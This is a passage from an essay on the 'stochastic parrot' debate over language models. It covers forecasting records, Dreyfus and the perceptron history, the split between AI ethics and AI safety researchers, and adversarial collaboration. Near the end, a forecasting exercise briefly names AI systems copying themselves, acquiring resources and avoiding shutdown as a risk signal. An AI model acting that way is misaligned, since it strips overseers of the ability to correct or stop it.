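Catherine Bracy's organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 groups that campaign on AI in California. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy calls Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. She thinks the left owes much of its success to the industry's bad behaviour. In her view, it doesn't matter politically whether human-level AI is close, because the technology is already changing society. But she thinks a movement that calls AI fake or inconsequential can't explain to people what it means for their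 work and families.

The usefulness of language models also doesn't settle questions about labour, and history supports the critics on this. In the podcast interview *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Merchant describes the "wide frame" that English stocking makers fought in the early 1800s. Skilled workers knitted each stocking in one piece. The wide frame let less skilled workers quickly make pieces of cloth and stitch them together, but these stockings fell apart sooner. The craftsmen made better stockings and still lost their livelihoods, because the machine was cheap. Merchant hears similar stories from illustrators who have lost work on companies' internal magazines and presentations, where a picture 60% or 70% as good is good enough.

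So a critic can object to how employers use AI without taking a view on whether it understands. Merchant himself says he would not call it useless. But the interviewer, Jon Bateman, points out that much depends on how capable the technology is. If companies are only using AI as an excuse for layoffs they wanted anyway and the technology then fails, the problem may end fairly quickly. If the models keep improving, the problem will last longer. A union needs to judge which case is more likely in order to bargain for the right things.

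Critics also say they have heard these claims before, since companies announce a revolution with every new product. The sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* with Bender, told KQED that AI hype depends on people's fear of being left behind. Aftermath quotes Merchant's view that the excitement of early 2026 was another industry-led cycle, which helped Anthropic and its rivals prepare to sell shares to the public. If companies would make the same announcement whether or not a model was much better, the announcement is hardly evidence. That is a good reason to discount press releases, but it doesn't apply to a proof that outsiders can check.

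### Ray and Guest's third position

Ray and Guest describe two responses among critics and reject both. The first, "epistemic dismissal", uses the parrot comparison to counter hype. The second, "pragmatic accommodation", treats each improvement in the models as a reason to update the critique. They think both groups are asking whether the models work, when the important questions are in what sense they work and at whose expense.

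Part of Ray and Guest's answer is that a student who has a model write an essay skips the thinking that the teacher assigned it for, even if the essay is excellent. They also argue that "AI literacy", as schools now teach it, reflects the same confusion that the courses are supposed to correct. Their political argument is that calling AI "infrastructure" makes it seem natural for some workers to lose their jobs, especially in work that women have mostly done.

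None of this becomes less true when a model gets better at mathematics, so Ray and Guest have good reason not to treat benchmark scores as a test of their view. But other evidence could count against it. They contrast "statistical pattern-matching" with the iterative, grounded processes that make up thinking, and they want people to use the parrot metaphor with "mechanistic precision". Anyone who examines a mechanism can find errors in a precise account of it. A reasoning model that tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again is working iteratively in at least a plain sense of the word. Researchers can also measure what students lose by delegating an essay.

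### How everyone else's forecasts did

The accusation implies that critics have been unusually slow to recognize AI progress. Todd (2026), who writes about the prospects for human-level AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took between six and eighteen.

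| What was forecast, and by whom | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved problem on the level of the Clay prizes (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
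| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts are among those he scores, and he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that progress was fast. Results for a shorter period look less dramatic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Forecasts were clearly too low only on a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. Much of the surprise therefore came in 2026. Todd also notes that most forecasters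 correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy so far.

Expecting too little from AI is therefore poor evidence that someone refuses to revise. Superforecasters, who earn the name partly by revising well, did worse than the AI experts. How people respond to their wrong forecasts is better evidence. Todd lists his, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He explains that one of his errors was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected it.

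Few of the critics gave numbers that anyone could score in this way. In autumn 2025 the magazine *n+1* did predict that progress would stall, in a passage Kagan-Kans quotes. The forecast was wrong, since scores on FrontierMath alone more than doubled over the following year. But it was the magazine's forecast, and neither the 2020 argument nor the 2021 paper depends on it.

Enthusiasts have made confident mistakes too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) takes his mistake as a sign that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs, but one profession is thin evidence for that. Hinton has admitted the mistake. He told the *New York Times*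 in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Tetlock's experts often said the same about their failed predictions. Hinton may be right, but the same explanation from a critic would sound like an evasion.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Within a year AI systems had solved several Erdős problems that really were open. The sceptics were right to correct Weil, but anyone who took his mistake as proof that AI would never solve an open Erdős problem was wrong.

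Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked why this had not happened, although Altman had said only that it might (Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*).

### The accusation, claim by claim

Whether a critic has refused to revise depends on whether the claim was empirical, how strong the evidence against it is, and whether the critic has openly acknowledged any change. Those questions have different answers for the five claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot":

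| Claim | Can evidence move it? | Evidence against it | Does the accusation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meaning by definition | No | Performance has no bearing on it | No, unless the critic also uses it to predict failure |
| No world model | Yes | Strong against the sweeping version, weak against the modest one | Yes, for the sweeping version |
| Certain tasks out of reach | Yes | Strong for arithmetic, weaker for the other tasks | Yes, for arithmetic |
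| Only recombination | Only if the critic states the size of the pieces | Strong, if the pieces are passages of text | In part |
| Nobody accountable for the text | Only the factual part | Performance has no bearing on it | No |

A critic who defines meaning in terms of human intent can keep that definition whatever the models do. But the definition doesn't justify predictions about what the models will be unable to do, like the one in the passage in *The Nation*. Bender's concession in May 2026 about models trained on both images and text is a small, public revision of how the argument applies, and it is evidence against the idea that she never revises her position.

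On world models, the accusation is fair when made against anyone who still says that a network trained on text contains only word statistics. Li and colleagues published the Othello results in 2022, and anyone who doubts them can repeat the experiment. It is less clear that Bender and her colleagues, who published the critique in 2021, ever made that claim, because linguists use "model of the world" in another sense. Bender and her colleagues could have prevented years of argument by saying which sense they meant.

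The case against the critics is best documented for arithmetic. When Bender and Koller presented their prediction about three plus five, GPT-3's scores had already refuted it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Bender co-wrote that autumn, cites the study that reported those scores but doesn't mention the prediction. The prediction was a passing remark in an appendix, and withdrawing it would have taken one sentence. Researchers have tested only easier or altered versions of the strict Java test and the question about jumping dogs, so nobody yet owes a retraction on those.

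More recently, Bender has demanded a theory before anyone extrapolates from test questions to capabilities. That is reasonable when someone says a model "can reason" because it passed an exam. The demand has much less force against the unit distance disproof, because mathematicians have checked the proof and saying that a model produced it involves no extrapolation. She set out this rule before the disproof, but it would leave very little that a model could do to change her mind.

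The claim that language models recombine existing material shows why critics need to specify their claims in advance. The unit distance disproof refutes the version in which chatbots rearrange passages of earlier text. But a critic who never says how large the pieces are can respond to every new proof by making them smaller, which is what Kagan-Kans complains about. The claim that models recombine known *methods* is more defensible, though it also applies to many human mathematicians.

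The accusation is entirely unfair when applied to the claim about accountability, because a better model could not change the factual part of that claim. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time still leaves open who is responsible for the other 1%, and people may check it less because it is usually right. A court or legislature could change the facts by making companies liable for what their chatbots tell people.

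## Why do positions in this debate harden?

Philosophers and AI researchers had a similar dispute in the 1960s. Enough time has passed to judge who was right and see why neither side gave way.

### Dreyfus and the chess program

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the field with alchemy, whose early successes had encouraged centuries of wasted effort. He pointed out that a chess program Simon had helped to write had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

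Dreyfus thought that people rely on a vague awareness of context, a sense of what is essential, and a tolerance for ambiguity, none of which a digital computer could have. He therefore expected computers to manage checkers and simple logic, but to make little progress with chess or difficult proofs and none with translating natural language or recognizing distorted patterns. Those last two tasks would need "computers of an entirely different sort". He concluded that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion".

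Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, answered in a long memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was close. Papert argued that the first has no bearing on research unless someone can say where the limit is. He also complained that Dreyfus judged all digital computers by the small machines of the time and never asked whether one with a million times the capacity might do better. The same objection applies to Bender and Koller's inference from GPT-2 to any pure language model.

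By then Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game, with his remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about the programs of 1965, not made a prediction. He was right about the remark, but he had also used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the boundary was near, and a decent chess program two years later counted against that.

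| Claim in Dreyfus's paper | How it has held up |
|---|---|
| Simon's predictions were far from coming true | Right. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997 |
| AI research tends to have early successes followed by unexpected difficulties | Right for decades, including two collapses in funding |
| Ambiguity and context would defeat programs that follow explicit rules | Largely right |
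| No digital computer could translate natural language or recognize distorted patterns | Wrong |
| The boundary of what digital computers can do was near | Wrong |

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) chose Dreyfus's paper as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In an earlier write-up, *AI prediction case study 2*, they call many of the paper's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and say Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. They think his main mistake was to push his claims to extremes. They also concede that AI researchers had good reason to doubt him at the time, because he was an outsider who contradicted the experts.

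Each side could therefore point to something it had got right. Dreyfus said in 2007 that he had won and that his opponents had given up, and this was fair about programs built from explicit rules. AI researchers could reply that digital computers kept doing things he had said they could not do. Language models do not settle the dispute, because they run on digital computers but do not use the hand-written rules he attacked.

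Both sides also made it socially risky to agree with the other. Dreyfus accused named researchers of misleading the public, and Papert accused him of incompetence. Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI did not dare be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public. The historian Daniel Crevier later wrote that researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's points much sooner if he had made them less aggressively.

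### How the perceptron controversy closed and reopened

Papert was also on the winning side of a dispute within AI about the predecessors of today's language models. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Marvin Minsky and Papert, who favoured programs that manipulate symbols, published a mathematical study of its limits in 1969.

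A small example shows the kind of limit they meant. A perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose it should fire when exactly one of two switches is on. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, it has to meet four conditions:

- only the first switch on: *w*₁ > *t*
- only the second switch on: *w*₂ > *t*
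- neither on: 0 ≤ *t*
- both on: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

The first two conditions together give *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the fourth condition must fail and no choice of weights works. But a second layer solves the problem. One unit fires if at least one switch is on, another fires if both are, and the output unit fires if the first does and the second doesn't.

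Minsky and Papert's proofs were about networks with one layer. They offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about networks with more layers. Yet many researchers took their book to show that neural networks as a whole were a dead end. To find out why, Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991).

Money was part of the reason. Rosenblatt depended on the US Office of Naval Research, which gave grants of about $40,000 to $50,000. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions, and it backed the symbolic approach. Rosenblatt could not get a security clearance, apparently because of his involvement in the peace movement, and from the mid-1960s funders increasingly wanted military applications. Other groups had already left the field because they could not find a good way to train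 multilayer networks. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that they had started their project partly because they thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks.

The controversy reopened in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published back-propagation, a successful method for training networks with several layers. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s, but met resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks. Minsky and Papert renewed their criticism in 1988, but this time it did not stop the field from growing.

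Olazaran holds that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ends, because people agree on which side was superior only once it ends. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran attributes the official reading of the 1969 proofs to the growing authority of symbolic AI. This account explains well why researchers concluded more than the proofs showed, but it explains the revival less well, because the new network researchers had a training method that worked and much faster computers as well as allies and funding. Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's navy funding, doubted that more money would have helped in the 1960s, because the hardware did not exist.

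The participants kept disagreeing about what had happened. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert wrote that he was not a neutral observer, because the standard history of neural networks gave him a part in a "romantic story". In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart presented the revival of neural networks as a return to a choice between two visions of AI from the early 1950s. They thought the symbolic approach had had its chance and that neural networks now deserved one.

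People on both sides of the language model debate mistake a narrow result for a general verdict, as researchers did in 1969. Some critics treated GPT-2's arithmetic errors as evidence about every pure language model. Some enthusiasts treat the unit distance disproof, which came from a post-trained system, as a refutation of the whole parrot critique.

### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

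The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, there is little point in trying to persuade anyone.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this in 2019. Among nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists, they identified 452 who had died while still active in research. They found the small fields where these scientists had worked by using software that measures how closely articles are related. Then they compared the flow of new articles into those fields with the flow into similar fields whose leading scientist had not died.

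After a death, the number of articles by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by about a fifth, while the number by everyone else rose by about 8%. The additional articles were more likely than usual to be highly cited, and most came from people who had worked in other fields, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. Few of the 452 scientists had been in a position to block anyone's grants or articles when they died. Azoulay and his colleagues suggest that outsiders hesitate to challenge a field's living leader.

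The study supports Planck's view that deaths can open up a field. But it doesn't show that old scientists are stubborn, because it measured who published rather than who changed their mind. In 1978 David Hull and two colleagues tested that more directly by checking how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation. In the language model debate, Hinton was 75 and Hofstadter 78 when they said in 2023 that AI had overturned some of their beliefs.

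The findings are also of little use in predicting when the critics of language models will give way. These critics do not keep anyone out of research on such models, and thousands of newcomers have joined the field in the past decade. The large AI companies are more likely than the critics to have the discouraging effect of an eminent life scientist, because their leading position may put off people with a different approach. The technology has also changed far faster than generations of scientists do. Only nine years passed between the invention of the transformer in 2017 and the proofs of 2026.

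### Who leaves the university

A group's opinion can become more extreme without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose a field has 50 optimists and 50 sceptics, all at universities, and 30 of the optimists but only 10 of the sceptics take jobs in industry:

| | Optimists | Sceptics | Share of optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, universities | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After, universities | 20 | 40 | 33% |
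| After, industry | 30 | 10 | 75% |

People in universities and companies now hear mostly from colleagues who agree with them. A journalist who calls only professors will conclude that the field is sceptical, but would conclude the opposite after calling only companies.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at the University of Cambridge and was one of the three researchers who reviewed Dreyfus's predictions, thinks something like this has happened. He told Kagan-Kans that the people most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately chosen to work in industry, partly because their work needs so much computing power. Kagan-Kans concludes that this has probably made companies too optimistic and universities too sceptical.

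Nur Ahmed and two colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. This does not show that optimists were more likely to go. Pay and computing power attract sceptics too, and people may become more optimistic after they join a company, because they see unreleased models or because their income and friendships now depend on its success. A study that recorded researchers' views before and after they changed jobs could separate these explanations.

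Publishing habits widen the gap. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Kagan-Kans that nobody who follows academic norms can take part in the conversation, because whatever they have to say is out of date by the time it is published. Bender, for example, dated an encyclopedia article on artificial intelligence 14 January 2026, but it came out on 25 June, five weeks after the unit distance disproof. But Mowshowitz exaggerates. AI researchers usually post their papers online before any review, and a conceptual argument does not become outdated as quickly as a test of a particular model. Speed also lets errors through on the other side, where Kevin Weil could post a mistaken claim about ten Erdős problems without anyone having to check it first.

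### Money, and the split between ethics and safety

People on every side have financial reasons not to change their minds, though the amounts at stake are very unequal. Many employees of AI companies own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and the companies can remove people who embarrass them, as Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell suggested to many researchers. Critics have books, lecture invitations and reputations to protect. Bender argues in the same encyclopedia article that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, and that John McCarthy and his colleagues chose it for their 1955 grant proposal to attract funders and set themselves apart from a rival group. Even if she is right, a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Anthropic, where Alpöge works, benefits from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with Claude,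 but the proof passed independent checks.

People who worry about AI are divided. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study present harms such as bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Researchers in AI safety mostly study whether people could lose control of much more capable systems. Both groups want to restrain AI companies, but ethics researchers often suspect that talk of superhuman AI helps those companies sell their products. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and it cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of the risks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors publicly objected that the letter inflated what the systems could do and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing.

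Three years later the disagreement was sharper. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from a panel on AI and extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Hanna said it was disappointing to see Sanders going "deeper and deeper into the doomer space". On the panel, the AI researcher David Krueger said he was worried about autonomous agents, not chatbots. In response, Bender described such agents as text-producing machines connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world".

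The word "random" does not fit agents that can finish long programming tasks. But in this setting, admitting that agents work well sounds like agreeing with Krueger, so judging their capability becomes a matter of taking sides. People in AI safety face the opposite pressure, because evidence that a model is weak makes their warnings seem less urgent.

Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher and the podcast's guest, attributed progressive support for the safety camp partly to money. Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about extinction from AI. Maréchal said its supporters were paying for election campaigns, fellowships and think tanks, which encouraged motivated reasoning. Money may have influenced some people, but that doesn't show that their warnings are wrong. She also said that an overwhelming scientific consensus rejects such fears.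 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject, but their answers are hard to reconcile with such a consensus.

Two studies from 2025 measured parts of this split. In one, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers on safety and ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them. If 70% of the researchers worked on one subject and everyone chose partners at random, 58% of pairs would still be within one community (0.7² + 0.3²), well below the observed share.

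Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the fear that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed some people headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. These participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Headlines in an experiment influence people less than years of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure how politicians divide their time between the two concerns. Still, the result weakens one of the main reasons for treating the other camp as an opponent.

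### Politics and social media

Kagan-Kans thinks views of AI have also split along political lines, at least among intellectuals. He finds American conservative magazines more willing to grant that the models think, or might help people think. According to a survey he cites, 44% of Republican political consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. But people can use a tool without believing it understands, and the general public doesn't show the same split on whether AI is welcome. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Sanders shows that the left isn't united on the subject.

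Social media makes it harder to disagree with one's own group. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, said in 2025 that he would post less on Bluesky, a network popular with the left, because talking about AI there was "really fraught". Kagan-Kans reports that a fairly well-known journalist replied, "Maybe we can chase him off the goddamn earth too." Ó hÉigeartaigh told Kagan-Kans that people regularly call him a useful idiot for the technology companies. Bender, on the other side, has faced years of abuse over the parrot metaphor, much of it misogynistic.

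These anecdotes don't show how common such behaviour is, but research on other topics suggests why it persists. In 2021 William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. A person who posts a mild concession gets no such reward and may lose allies.

Salvaggio's exchange with Bender on Bluesky began when his post about stepping back from the parrot metaphor went viral without its context. He notes in Cybernetic Forests that she had objected to his phrase "AI technology is advancing", though she had co-written a paper with "the advancement of large language models" in its title. He could not find a substantial point on which they disagreed, and felt that she had not given him the good faith needed to look for one. This is only his side, and Bender has reason to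 be cautious, because many people rephrase her argument in order to dismiss it.

In the same exchange Bender called the metaphor a "shibboleth", a word that shows which group a person belongs to. Someone who says "stochastic parrot" may be making a claim about training data, but listeners also take it as a sign of loyalty. Enthusiasts use the phrase this way too. Altman's joke that he was a stochastic parrot himself showed which side he was on, and Bender reads it as an attempt to weaken a description that threatened his company's claims. Maréchal likewise complained of "doomer shibboleths" in a speech by Sanders. Once a phrase marks a group, people who stop using it seem to be leaving the group, even if they have only found a more accurate phrase.

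### What a public debate can settle

Bender and Sébastien Bubeck had already published very different kinds of evidence when they debated at the Computer History Museum on 25 March 2025. Bender's case rests on a definition of understanding as a connection between language and something outside it. Bubeck's 2023 paper on GPT-4 reported what the model could do. For example, when asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it suggested laying the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book to support the laptop. That sensible answer is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show understanding by Bender's definition, which doesn't predict that a model will fail at such tasks.

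A debate like this can show an audience that two people are using one word in different senses, and it can make them answer objections they might prefer to avoid. It is a poor way to establish facts, because nobody can run an experiment on stage and the better speaker may not be the one who is right. It also discourages concessions. Bubeck worked for OpenAI, and Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* was due out in May, so saying "I was wrong about that" in front of an audience would have hurt Bubeck or Bender professionally.

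Five months later Bubeck announced a result that was easier to check. GPT-5 Pro had improved on a recent mathematics paper about gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The paper had proved that the method behaves in a certain orderly way for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the slope can change, and the model extended the proof to 1.5/*L*. The paper's human authors had meanwhile reached 1.75/*L*, so the model's result was not the best known, but anyone with the right training could verify its proof. The proof settled a small question about the model's ability but did not affect Bender's definition.

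### Working with an opponent

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a different method, which he called adversarial collaboration. People who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what each side's view predicts, often with a neutral colleague to referee.

One such project was about money and happiness. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published the results in 2023. They found that happiness kept rising with income for most people, but levelled off at about $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth or so. Kahneman and Deaton's questions had been good for detecting unhappiness but poor for telling happy people from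 very happy ones, so they had mistaken the unhappy minority's pattern for everyone's.

This worked because both sides accepted the same measure of happiness. Agreement is harder to reach when the two sides dispute the concept itself. In a large project on consciousness, supporters of two leading theories agreed on predictions, and independent laboratories tested them by recording the brain activity of 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted some key predictions of each theory, but neither side gave up. In 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers had signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience. Still, the project put the failed predictions on record, so later supporters of either theory have to account for them.

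The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds, such as an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

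But the sceptics and the concerned group also found that they agreed more than they had thought. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon this might happen.
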